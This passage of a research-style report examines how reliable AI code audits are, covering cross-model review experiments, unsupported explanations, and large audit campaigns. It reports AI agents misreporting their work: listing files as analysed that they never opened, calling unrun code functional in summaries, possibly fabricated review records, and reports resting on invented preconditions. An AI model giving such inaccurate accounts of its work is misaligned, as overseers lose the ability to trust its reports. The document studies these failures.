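The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Opus reviews did together. The Opus reviews also varied, matching 56, 37 and 29 errors in the three runs.

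On the 29 artifacts for which all the necessary sessions worked, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 matched 76. A difference of six errors could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the company would gain from using two different models or from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer.

The figure of 85 is also the highest for any mixed pair. Depending on which runs were combined, mixed pairs matched 67 to 85 errors, and pairs of fresh-context reviews matched 45 to 64. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro to the best mixed pair raised the total only from 85 to 87.

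Song looked for the same advantage in published results from another benchmark, in which models had checked responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2. A mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses than two same-model reviews, which could be chance. The models doing the checking dated from early 2024 or before and only had to say whether a response contained an error, so this neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

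Reviewing in a fresh context rather than the same session did not noticeably change which errors Opus found. Of the planted errors that at least one of two fresh-context reviews found, both found 52% on average. The overlap was 60% between a fresh-context and a same-session review, but 46% between a fresh-context review and one by GPT-5.4. This is consistent with different models tending to miss different errors, but overlap is also lower when one reviewer finds many more errors than the other.

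A small additional test resembles a security audit more closely. Three models examined two C libraries, of about 8,900 and 3,100 lines, each taking the role of an attacker, a defender and a software architect in turn. Different models in the same role shared about 15% of their findings, while the same model in different roles shared about 23%. Changing the prompt, like changing the model, therefore produced many new findings, and it costs less than adopting another model. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and invented flaws would also lower the overlap.

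In two of the three roles, one model reported no flaws in the smaller library. Song did not determine whether this was because the code had no such flaws, the model missed them, or the output failed.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The experiment has not been peer reviewed, and Song, its only author, is unusually open about its weaknesses. The most serious is that the 360 same-model sessions exist only as summaries that an AI session transcribed into files, without the original output. In one run of same-session reviews, the descriptions of 92% of the findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run because the reviews may never have been genuine.

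Excluding the doubtful run affects the conclusion about fresh-context review. With the run included, the score for same-session review falls from 27.1% to 24.5%, and fresh-context review looks clearly better unless one corrects for the number of comparisons. Without it, most of that apparent advantage disappears. The remaining same-model records may be sound, but nobody can check them against what Opus wrote.

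The automatic matching also adds uncertainty. A finding with the right line number counts as a match even if it describes the wrong problem, and a real flaw that isn't on the list counts as a false positive. The program compares keywords as well as line numbers, but the artifacts and the answer key are all in Korean, while 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run are in English. It may therefore have undercounted Opus's correct findings. Nobody has checked a sample of the matches by hand.

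GPT-5.4 may have had another kind of advantage, which was access to the answer key. It ran inside Codex, which can read files in its working directory, and the records don't show which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the key, but the model could still have read it.

Every artifact also came from the same author model, so the experiment can't show whether Opus would be equally useful reviewing GPT-5.4's code, or whether GPT-5.4 simply reviews everything better.

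Finally, Opus planted the errors deliberately. When a model audits its own code, the mistakes that matter most are those that came from a false assumption, since it may make the same assumption in a new session. To measure how often it approves such mistakes, researchers would have to have several models write programs, leave their mistakes in, and have every model review every program. Crupi and colleagues used much of this design, but with single functions and judges that could barely tell correct code from wrong code.

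## Cases in which the auditor explained code it had not understood

An audit report consists mostly of explanations. For each finding, the auditor model explains what the code does and why this is dangerous, and a clean report often explains why the code is safe. A manager at the company with the order service will probably read these explanations and not the code. They can be wrong even when the verdict is right, and they read just as smoothly when the auditor hasn't properly analyzed the code.

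An unsupported explanation is an account of what code does, or why it is safe or unsafe, that the auditor gives without the reading or test needed to establish it. A reader can identify one by working out what the auditor would have had to open or run, then checking for that step in the session record, which logs the files it opened and the commands it ran. For example, if the auditor writes that `sanitize_input` removes quotation marks, the record should show that it read the body of the function or tested it. If the record shows neither, the explanation is unsupported, even if it is correct.

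An unsupported explanation can still be correct. Programmers usually choose names that fit, so a model that guesses what a function does from its name will often be right. Also, a session record can show that a file entered the model's context window, but not that the model understood the code.

People often say that a model "rationalises" in such cases. This fairly describes the text, which gives a conclusion and then reasons that did not establish it. But readers can't infer a motive from the text, because it would look the same whether the model had misread a line, relied on outdated knowledge or filled in what security reports usually contain.

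### Flaws that the auditor explained away

The ImageMagick leak that Claude Code judged safe, mentioned earlier, is an example. With invented names for everything except the variable, the function in the file `psd.c` looks roughly like this:

```c
compressed_pixels = allocate(size);   /* line 2770 */
if (problem)
    return 0;                         /* line 2785 */
/* ... */
release(compressed_pixels);           /* line 2831 */
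```

Claude Code relied on the release at line 2831, which the early return skips. Li and colleagues knew the explanation was wrong because the leak was on their list of known flaws. Without such a list, a reader who looked up line 2831 would have found what Claude Code described and might have stopped checking.

The models that cleared the WordPress plugin Responsive Lightbox made a similar mistake. They cited real escaping, but later code undid it. In both cases, the auditor pointed to a safeguard that existed without establishing that it worked on the path in question. To check such an explanation, a person has to trace the order in which the code runs, which takes longer than confirming that the safeguard exists.

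An auditor can also draw a false all-clear from a search that did not do what it was meant to do. Suppose the agent auditing the order service wants to list every database query and runs this command:

```sh
grep -rn "cursor.execute|cursor.executemany" .
```

Without the option `-E`, `grep` treats the vertical bar as an ordinary character, not as the intended "or", so the command looks for lines that contain both names with a bar between them. The service has no such line, so `grep` prints nothing, just as it would for a program without any queries. If the agent then writes that the service runs no queries of this kind, the session record will contain a search that seems to support the claim. A person checking the record would have to notice the missing option to find the mistake.

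### Sound code that the auditor accused

Names can mislead an auditor into reporting false flaws as well as missing real ones. In C++, `new` is a keyword that allocates memory, but in C it can be an ordinary variable name. When Li and colleagues examined the tools' false findings, they found one in which a model took a variable called `new` for a pointer to newly allocated memory. The model assumed that the pointer might be null and reported a flaw where the program used it. It kept this assumption throughout its explanation of the code path.

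Sometimes the auditor needs a fact that isn't in the code. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research done largely by AI agents, published Claude Code's audits of the submitted programs on its website. Its *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 concerns a system that writes fabricated research papers and tests whether AI reviewers accept them. The system's configuration file names the OpenAI models `gpt-5`, `gpt-4.1`, `o3` and `o4-mini`. Claude Code wrote that these names did not exist in OpenAI's public API "as of January 2025" and classed the problem as critical.

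The audit is dated 14 October 2025. By then OpenAI had released all four models (GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in April, GPT-5 in August). The mention of January suggests that Claude Code treated what it had learned in training as current, though the report gives no source for that date. The auditor needed OpenAI's current list of models, and reading more of the submission would not have helped. Without that list, it had grounds to write only that it did not recognise the names.

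The mistake affected other parts of the report. Claude Code called the empty API keys in the configuration normal for submitted code, but said that, together with the "non-existent" names, they suggested private infrastructure. It also cited the names as one reason the code was unlikely to reproduce the paper's results, listed them as inconsistencies between code and paper, and advised reviewers to demand an explanation from the authors. A reader could easily take these passages for separate pieces of evidence, although they all depend on the same false belief.

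The overall rating of high risk may still have been reasonable, because Claude Code also complained that the submission contained no experimental results and no scripts for calculating the paper's statistics. Neither complaint depends on the model names, so the authors would have had to answer both anyway.

Song counted errors of this kind in the experiment on cross-model review. The outside models produced 1,995 false positives, and Song classed 187 of them as model bias, meaning that the reviewer based the finding on its own training rather than on a defect in the work. In 136 of these (73% of the bias group and about 7% of all false positives), the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to the author model did not exist.

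Song sorted the false positives by keyword without validating the result, so the 136 may include some correct findings. Author models do sometimes call functions that no library contains, and a company would want an audit to report those calls. But an auditor relying on memory can't distinguish an invented function from one added to a library after the auditor's training. It can do so by checking the installed library or its current documentation.

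Claude Code's "critical" rating was only weak evidence that the finding about model names was true. In Song's data, cross-model reviewers labelled 70.0% of their true positives as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false positives. If 30% of all findings are real, a finding with one of these labels has about a 35% chance of being real. The labels were more informative when the author model reviewed its own work, giving them to 54.5% of its true positives and 28.2% of its false positives. Under the same assumption, a finding with one of those labels has about a 45% chance of being real.

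### An audit that vouched for code nobody had run

An auditor can also give a program unsupported praise. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 covers scripts that analyse 51 logs of one person's work with an AI system. Claude Code called the code functional and wrote that the results were computed from real data. It confirmed this by comparing figures in the paper with those in the output files, which matched exactly.

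But the authors had supplied both the paper and the output files, so the match shows only that they copied their figures correctly. To establish that the scripts produce those figures, someone would have to run the scripts on the logs and compare the new output with the old. In the middle of the report, Claude Code acknowledged that it could not verify the pipeline without executing it. But it called the code functional without this reservation in the opening summary and the final assessment, the parts a busy reader is most likely to see.

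The report also contradicts itself on simpler matters. It is dated 15 October 2024 at both the beginning and the end, but it cites changes to the code from 15 July to 22 August 2025. Claude Code even used the July and August dates to point out that the authors' figure of 37 days should be 38. The report also says that each log file is between 843 kilobytes and 1.1 megabytes, and that all 51 together are 21 megabytes. Fifty-one files of 843 kilobytes would already total about 43 megabytes, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

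Neither slip affects the verdict on the submission, but both are useful because a reader can check them without knowing the code. They show that an audit report can give an exact number that did not come from a measurement.

### Plausible causes that were wrong

The nonexistent bug that Trail of Bits describes was reported in Vendetect, a tool that compares two Git repositories to find code copied between them. When a developer ran it on a repository, it crashed with a stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress when a program fails). Claude analysed the trace and blamed a complex recursive function. A recursive function calls itself, and in Python too many nested calls can exhaust the space reserved for them. Claude opened a detailed bug report and submitted a change that replaced the recursion with a loop.

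The engineer who reviewed the change had written the original function some months earlier, and he found Claude's explanation plausible. The change stopped the crash, but Vendetect now produced no output and its unit tests failed, because Claude's rewrite had broken the function's logic.

The original function was not at fault, since its inputs allow it to call itself only a few times. After restoring it and reproducing the crash, the engineer found the cause within minutes. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter. Both men were using macOS, which by default treats such names as the same, so Git reported an error. Vendetect passed the error on and printed a stack trace after it. The engineer later changed Vendetect to handle this case and print a clearer message.

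Claude's explanation convinced an expert who knew the code, and the symptom disappeared after the repair. People often rely on both of these checks, but neither was good evidence for the diagnosis. A crash can also disappear because the program no longer does the work that led to it, which may be what happened here. The unit tests exposed the error because they checked for the output Vendetect was supposed to produce. Maintainers of a project without such tests might have accepted the change.

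Claude made this diagnosis while repairing code after a crash, not during a static audit, but it gave a location, a cause and a proposed fix, as an audit finding would. The case also shows how an auditor can misapply a sound general rule. Deep recursion is risky in Python, but Claude didn't check whether this recursion was deep, and it wasn't.

Auditors make a related mistake when they supply the missing condition themselves. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, an undated post by a developer who writes as defnull, describes AI-assisted reports that the developer received. Each one assumes that something else has already gone wrong:

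- A web application serves files from a public folder. If somebody has put a link to the system's password file in that folder, visitors may be able to read the file.
- A web framework lets programmers add headers to a response. If a programmer inserts a visitor's text without checking it, and the server also ignores the standard for valid headers, an attacker can inject headers of their own.
- An application stores data in signed cookies, in a Python format that can run code when the server loads it. If the signing key leaks, an attacker can run code on the server.
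- An internal function does not handle text with invalid bytes. The report claims that an attacker could use this to disrupt the service, but gives no way to reach the function from outside.

Every step in these reports can be correct. For example, an attacker who has the signing key could forge a cookie. But the claim that the audited software is at fault is unsupported, because the auditor has not shown that an attacker could meet the starting condition, in this case getting the key. According to defnull, this happens most often when someone explicitly asks an AI to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones.

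The fourth report came with a proof of concept, a small program meant to demonstrate the flaw. It called the internal function directly and so bypassed the checks that normally surround it. The auditor had run something, but the test established only that the function fails on invalid bytes. Whether an attacker can deliver those bytes depends on the code that calls the function. (A later section discusses what a proof of concept has to demonstrate.)

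The third example is less clear-cut than the others. A leaked key would let an attacker forge cookies even with an ordinary data format, but with this format it would also let them take over the server. defnull accepts that a real bug deserves a fix if it greatly increases the damage from another common problem, and some maintainers would apply that reasoning here. The company might therefore want to know about the weakness, provided the report makes clear that an attacker would need the key first.

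The table applies the test from the start of this section to the main cases.

| Case | The auditor's claim | What would have established it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageMagick | A later line releases the memory | Following the function from its early return |
| Variable called `new` | The variable points to newly allocated memory | Reading the variable's declaration |
| Submission 284 | Four OpenAI models do not exist | Consulting OpenAI's current list of models |
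| Submission 157 | The scripts produce the paper's figures | Running the scripts on the logs |
| Vendetect | A recursive function causes the crash | Reading the Git error and measuring how deep the recursion goes |
| Function that decodes text | An attacker can disrupt the service | Sending invalid bytes through the public interface |

### How often this happens

Cases like these can't show how often auditors give unsupported explanations, because people publish the errors that somebody caught, and they prefer the striking ones. They rarely report unsupported explanations that turned out to be true, and they can't report false ones that convinced everybody. The cases also can't be used to compare models, since each comes from a different task. To measure the rate, researchers have to compare a whole set of reports with the session records behind them.

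*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of whether agents running on Claude had opened the files they cited. The agents searched older versions of 19 C and C++ projects for 108 known flaws, using written guidance, based on past vulnerabilities, about where to look in a program and which 13 patterns to suspect there. In the 26 runs checked, only 2 of 402 findings cited a file that the agent had not opened. Both were in the same run, and the agent had not invented the code, because its text searches had shown it short excerpts.

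The agents' claims about what they had examined were less reliable. In 10 of 47 runs (21%, 95% confidence interval about 12% to 35%), the report listed files or whole groups of files as analysed, or as free of findings, although the agent had neither opened nor searched them. Affected reports typically contained such claims about four files. In an audit of the image library libtiff, the agent claimed to have analysed all 34 files but had not read the lowest-priority groups.

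This count was lenient because it credited the agent with files that its helper agents had read or that it had seen only as search results. A stricter count on 26 runs credited only the main agent's own reading. It gave an upper bound of 60% for one group of medium-sized projects, but found no such claims in six runs on small projects.

Someone who receives an audit can check a finding by looking at the code it cites, but can check a claim such as "all other files analysed, no issues" only against the session record. In this experiment, the agents made the second kind of claim without support more often than the first.

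Kawakoya and colleagues attribute the inflated claims mainly to the required report format, which had a slot for each of the 13 patterns. The agents tended to stop once they had gone through the patterns that seemed relevant, even though they had been told never to stop until they had found every vulnerability. In the libtiff audit, the agent stopped after 40 files and said it had enough data, while an agent with guidance about where to look, but without the 13 patterns, read 67 files. In the binutils programming tools, an agent with the full guidance stopped reading one file at line 7,999, before reaching the flawed function, which begins at line 9,287.

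That diagnosis is tentative because it comes from the records of three audits, each run once per set of instructions. The researchers also measured inflated claims only in runs with the full guidance, so an agent with a plain prompt might make more or fewer of them. Still, a company that asks for a report with fixed headings should not take a completed report as a sign that the agent finished reading.

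Li and colleagues attributed about one in five of Claude Code's false findings to reading too little of the surrounding code, which is the closest figure to a rate of unsupported accusations. Codex assigned the causes, so they are an AI's explanations of another tool's mistakes. People checked 425 of Codex's labels across all the tools and agreed with 87.76% of them. Most of the disagreements were about findings that were wrong for several reasons.

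### The right place for the wrong reason

An auditor can also point to flawed code but misdescribe the flaw. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2024), Ullah, Han and colleagues tested eight leading models of the time on short pieces of code. They reported that the models often reasoned incorrectly or gave reasons that did not match their answers, and that renaming functions or variables could change an answer. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current auditors.

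Kawakoya and colleagues report newer figures, though they did not design their experiment to repeat the earlier one. An agent without the special guidance reported something in the right function for 22 of the 108 known flaws. Three other models then judged whether each report described the real flaw, a related one with the same underlying mechanism, or something unrelated. On average, they judged about 6 of the 22 (29%) unrelated. With the guidance, agents reported something in the right function for 35 flaws, of which about 14 reports (39%) were judged unrelated.

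Some of the unrelated reports may describe other real flaws in the same function, so these percentages may overstate how often the explanations were wrong. The judges were also language models, and each agent ran only once per version of the code. Still, the figures suggest that an auditor's measured recall depends a good deal on whether researchers check the explanation or only the location. The guidance raised the number of flaws found from 22 to 35 when only the location had to match, but only from about 12 to 13 when the report also had to describe the real flaw.

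The recall figures given earlier for Codex and Claude Code were based on location alone, so some successes may include wrong explanations. The right location may be enough for a programmer who will examine the function anyway. A wrong explanation is more dangerous when another agent uses it to repair the code, because that agent may fix a problem that doesn't exist and leave the real one in place.

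## The record of AI audits on real software

Public projects and large audit campaigns provide some evidence of how often developers use AI audits and whether anyone fixes the reported flaws, neither of which experiments can show.

### How often AI reviews AI-written code

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a person or an agent proposes a change to a program by opening a pull request, which others can review before the project accepts it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, looked for pull requests by AI agents in public projects from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They identified 2,830,284, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269. (Both kinds of review took place in 4,773 cases.)

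AI review of these pull requests is recent. Fewer than a hundred were reviewed this way in the first quarter of 2025, compared with about 80,000 in the third. The true numbers are higher, because the researchers counted an agent only if it left recognisable text or used an account that its vendor controlled. The data doesn't include reviews by people, who may have checked the same pull requests (the next section discusses how much AI-written code people check).

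The choice of reviewing product seems to depend mainly on what comes with the tool that wrote the code. Of the reviewed pull requests that GitHub's Copilot wrote, about 96% got a review from Copilot itself. Claude Code almost never reviewed its own pull requests, with 10 such cases compared with 2,042 reviews by other products. These figures don't show how common cross-model review is, because two products can run on the same model.

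Three of the four products that the researchers could compare wrote more comments when they reviewed their own work:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by the same product | By another product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Nobody checked whether the comments were right, so the difference does not show that these products are stricter with their own code or better at recognizing their own mistakes. A reviewer that writes more comments may have found more flaws or raised more false alarms, and the code may have given it more to comment on. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups by size, language or project, and most of the difference comes from a minority of pull requests with very many comments.

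### Flaws in 28 applications built by AI agents

Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* describes a test in which the security firm Theori looked for flaws in 28 applications built by AI agents. The agents ran on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each application started from a specification, a casual prompt or an old PHP program to be rewritten. Theori's testing platform produced 8,827 detections. After merging duplicates and trying to build a proof of concept for each remaining detection, the firm judged 434 flaws to be real, or about 15 per application.

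The 434 are only 5% of the raw detections, but many of the rest were duplicates. The published figures don't separate the duplicates from the detections that Theori could not confirm, so they don't show what share were false.

Theori expected many injection flaws but found very few, because the models used safe database calls without being told to. The most common problem, 21% of the findings, was that a visitor could exhaust the application's resources, for instance by requesting an unlimited number of records at once. Exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys written into the code, made up close to half of the critical findings. Flaws that let users reach other people's data made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in the much larger rewritten program. Theori thinks the share was higher there because an agent can easily check ownership in one place but leaves gaps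 when it has to apply the same rule across hundreds of addresses.

To judge two of these problems, an auditor needs to know how many requests the order service should expect and who may see which orders. The company could help by writing both down. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says that models struggle with flaws that let a service be overwhelmed, because finding them requires an understanding of the whole system.

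Theori, which sells this kind of testing, commissioned the applications, ran the audit and confirmed the results. The proofs of concept make it less likely that the 434 flaws are false positives. They also mean the audit was not purely static, and they can't show what the platform missed.

### Project Glasswing

The largest campaign with detailed public figures is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations, including Cloudflare, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. It also used the model to search open-source software. By 22 May, the model had reported an estimated 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first update.

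People had by then assessed 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, where the model built an attack that forges certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the visitor's computer.

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard had grown to 37,966 candidates by 2 November. Six outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. It sent 3,225 of the reported findings to maintainers without outside review, some at the maintainers' request.

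The 94.2% precision is far above any in the experiments on known flaws, but it was measured more leniently. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. The latter may be in code that an attacker can't normally reach, or outside what the project promises to protect against, so some are weaknesses but not vulnerabilities in the terms of the first section. The firms also gave priority to findings with high severity ratings, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 candidates that they have not reviewed. Anthropic's definition of a candidate also includes crashes, so the model didn't only read code.

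Patches are stronger evidence, because maintainers decide whether a report justifies changing the code, but they come slowly. A copy of the May dashboard preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, shows 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November the share had risen to 12%. An unpatched report may still be correct, and Anthropic says that several maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Scanning is much faster. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how the foundation's staff used the newer Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 repositories in three days in August.

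Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has repeatedly compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. In September, the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November, he counted 217 in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). He also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 7,349 entries, and questioned whether the confirmation rate could be right.

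A duplicate is still a real flaw under Anthropic's definition, so the duplicates don't refute the rate. Some withdrawals don't either, because Anthropic edits an entry's details by withdrawing it and creating a new one. But duplicates and withdrawals together make up 28% of the ledger, so the number of findings overstates the number of distinct flaws. Anthropic acknowledged this in November, when it removed duplicates from its count of reported findings and the total fell. The gap between 217 and 629 fixes is harder to explain. Slow updates to the ledger may explain part of it, but Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the article appeared.

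Garrity also compared severity ratings and found that, among the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that serious. The outside firms had also lowered many of the ratings in May. A company that reads only the findings marked "critical" will therefore read many that are less serious.

Anthropic keeps most details secret until maintainers have had time to fix a flaw. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that this left outsiders with little choice but to trust the company. The ledger partly addresses this. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the finding that would change if the description did. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the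 text hasn't changed since the hash was published. This doesn't show that the finding was right, and it doesn't cover the 30,000 or so candidates that aren't in the ledger.

### Four other campaigns

Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its browser Firefox. By Anthropic's account, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes*, an opinion piece by a software engineer, notes that Mozilla's public advisory groups these flaws into 41 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. Both counts are correct, but the 271 can't be compared directly with another project's CVE count. Mozilla owns the code and changed it in response to the findings, which is stronger confirmation than a verdict from the model's vendor. The figures don't include the findings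 that Mozilla rejected, so they can't be used to calculate precision.

GitHub's Security Lab, whose auditing agents found the flaws in Outline and Rocket.Chat, says that maintainers fix 95% of the issues it reports to them. Peter Stöckli told Help Net Security that a researcher validates every report, filters out most low-severity findings, includes a proof of concept and offers to help with the fix. The fix rate therefore depends on the researchers' work as well as the agents'. If the researchers reported 20 findings and maintainers fixed 19, the rate would be 95% whether the agents had produced 25 findings or 1,000. Stöckli didn't say how many reports the rate covers.

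In June, OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, which offers similar help to open-source projects. Tech Trenches reports that the program covered 19 projects and filed 64 pull requests in its first week, and that Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding before a maintainer saw it. A pull request includes a proposed change, which saves the maintainer work if the change is good. The number filed doesn't show how many the maintainers accepted.

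NOVA, a system built by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, has produced the largest count of confirmed flaws, but that count is also the hardest to check. NOVA read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* notes that NOVA's own pipeline confirmed them, and that Unit 42 has not named any affected project, published a CVE number or said when it told the maintainers. Fewer than a hundred of the projects produced over half of the findings, so the total depends heavily on a few large programs.

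Only 8% of NOVA's findings were of kinds that fuzzers are good at finding, such as memory errors. Most of the rest were flaws like missing permission checks, which don't make a program crash. If the findings are real, AI auditors add most to older tools by finding flaws of this second kind. The best outside evidence that they are real is that 85 findings matched flaws in public records, most of which appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA found the flaws. Other people evidently judged those flaws to be real, but they make up 0.6% of NOVA's findings.

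| Campaign | Unit counted | Who confirmed it | Fixed | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source projects | 37,966 candidates | Firms engaged by Anthropic confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed | 629 by Anthropic's count; its ledger shows 217 | Partly, once Anthropic publishes a finding |
| Firefox 150 | 271 flaws | Mozilla | 271 | Partly, through the 41 CVE entries |
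| GitHub Security Lab | Reports sent, number not given | The lab's researchers | 95% by the lab's own account | Individual published flaws, but not the rate |
| Patch the Planet, first week | 64 pull requests | Engineers at Trail of Bits | No figure given | Public pull requests, but not the discarded findings |
| NOVA | 14,090 flaws | NOVA's own pipeline | No figure given | No |

None of these counts measures recall. The 271 fixes in one version of Firefox could cover most of its flaws or only a small part of them. Unit 42 could roughly estimate recall by taking every flaw that other people have published in the 3,915 projects since the scan, leaving out those in newer code, and calculating the share that NOVA had already reported. The 85 matches are the numerator of that fraction, but without the denominator, recall could be 80% or 8%. The estimate would be too high if the other people used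 similar tools and so found the same easy flaws.

### What arrives at the maintainers

Experts screened the reports in most of these campaigns, but many of the AI reports that maintainers receive are unscreened. A report may take its sender a few minutes of prompting, and the maintainer, often a volunteer, then needs hours to check the claim. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May that AI had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He objected mainly to duplicate reports, which arise because many people run the same tools on the same code. He asked people to understand a flaw before reporting it and to send a patch.

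A duplicate report can still be correct. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen several people independently find the same flaw after an AI tool had identified it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because someone else may soon find any flaw they know about.

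People who run the same models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so they could report this many duplicates even if many hard flaws remain.

GitHub both sends and receives such reports. Its product security team complained about submissions without a proof of concept and about theoretical attacks that fail on inspection. Some of these attacks probably rely on invented preconditions like those discussed earlier. GitHub now requires people to validate AI-assisted findings themselves and include a working proof of concept, which moves much of the work of checking back to the sender. Small projects have fewer options, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that their maintainers fear becoming the next target.

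### The experience of curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, one of his weekly emails, he counted six security reports in seven days. Two were plainly worthless AI output, and one described a real problem. But people using AI tools had also reported all three vulnerabilities that the curl project was preparing to announce.

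Early in 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports and stopped accepting them through the reporting platform HackerOne. The replacements, GitHub and email, worked less well, so the project returned to HackerOne about a month later but did not bring back the rewards. By April, Stenberg said that worthless reports were no longer a problem. More reports were arriving, many of them written with AI, and a higher share described real vulnerabilities than in 2024. He credits the end of the rewards, though AI models also improved over the same months and may have helped. The new difficulty was finding time to handle the larger number of good reports.

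Stenberg has also published results from three AI-assisted audits of curl, which differ in how much people had screened the findings:

| Audit | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 after a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs | 6 of the first 34 vulnerabilities checked |

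Garrity notes that three of the other four findings in the May audit were false positives and the fourth was a bug without security consequences. The OSS Scanner service lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had requested its scan, and that Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low severity in its report. Of the 34 he had examined by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were, and the status of the other 9 was not reported. The precision on those 34 is between 18% and 44%, depending on how many of the 9 were real.

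That is far below Glasswing's 94.2%, although both rely on Claude models. Part of the gap comes from different standards, because Stenberg counted only vulnerabilities and the outside firms had concentrated on findings with high ratings. Curl is also unusual. The report on the May audit, quoted in Stenberg (2026), calls it one of the most thoroughly tested and audited C programs in existence. An equally good auditor will have lower precision on such code because there are fewer flaws left to find.

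Curl's record also suggests that an audit can miss vulnerabilities. The May audit covered 178,000 lines and led to one confirmed vulnerability. Five weeks later, in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release and that he saw no sign of a slowdown. At most one of them could have come from the May report. Some may have been known before the audit or have entered the code after it, so we can't calculate the audit's recall from these numbers. But the short list in May did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws.

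### Developers who audit their own code

Developers can also run AI audits on their own code. In early 2026, the developers of UDisks and libblockdev, which manage disks on Linux, had Claude Opus 4.6 review about 100,000 lines of C. The reviews led to 235 reported issues, none of them a serious security flaw, and the developers fixed more than 200. The largest group was 41 memory leaks and similar resource-handling mistakes. Many of these were in code that runs only after an error, which tests rarely reach. Another 27 issues were language and documentation errors.

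The developers were pleased, and their procedure explains much of the success. One of them confirmed each issue before anyone changed the code, and another reviewed the fix. They didn't have to persuade an outsider, and a false finding took up only the time that someone familiar with the function needed to dismiss it. They repeated the reviews until almost none of the new findings were real. But the same arrangement doesn't guarantee a good result. *AI Finds the Holes* also describes using an agent to review ordinary changes, and reports that most of its findings are false.

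The wording of the request made a large difference. When the UDisks developers asked only for a code review, Claude praised the project's security and reported no critical issues. When they asked it to report any issues or bugs, it listed 16 in the same project, three of high severity. The first answer was closer to a general description of the project, though it looked like a clean report. The company with the order service could easily get the same kind of answer by asking an agent whether the code looks good.

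The developers also tested whether Claude would find two vulnerabilities that outsiders had recently reported in UDisks. In both, a function that required special permission did not check for it, and two developers had overlooked this when they reviewed the original change. Claude missed both flaws in two general reviews. In a third review, the developers asked it to focus on security, and one of its helper agents noticed that similar functions in the same file contained the check.

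## How findings are confirmed and what people still have to check

The UDisks developers could quickly tell whether Claude's findings were correct because they knew the code. The company with the order service has six findings to check, but nobody there has read the whole program. The table lists the five main ways the company can check a finding, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Check | What a positive result shows | How it can still mislead |
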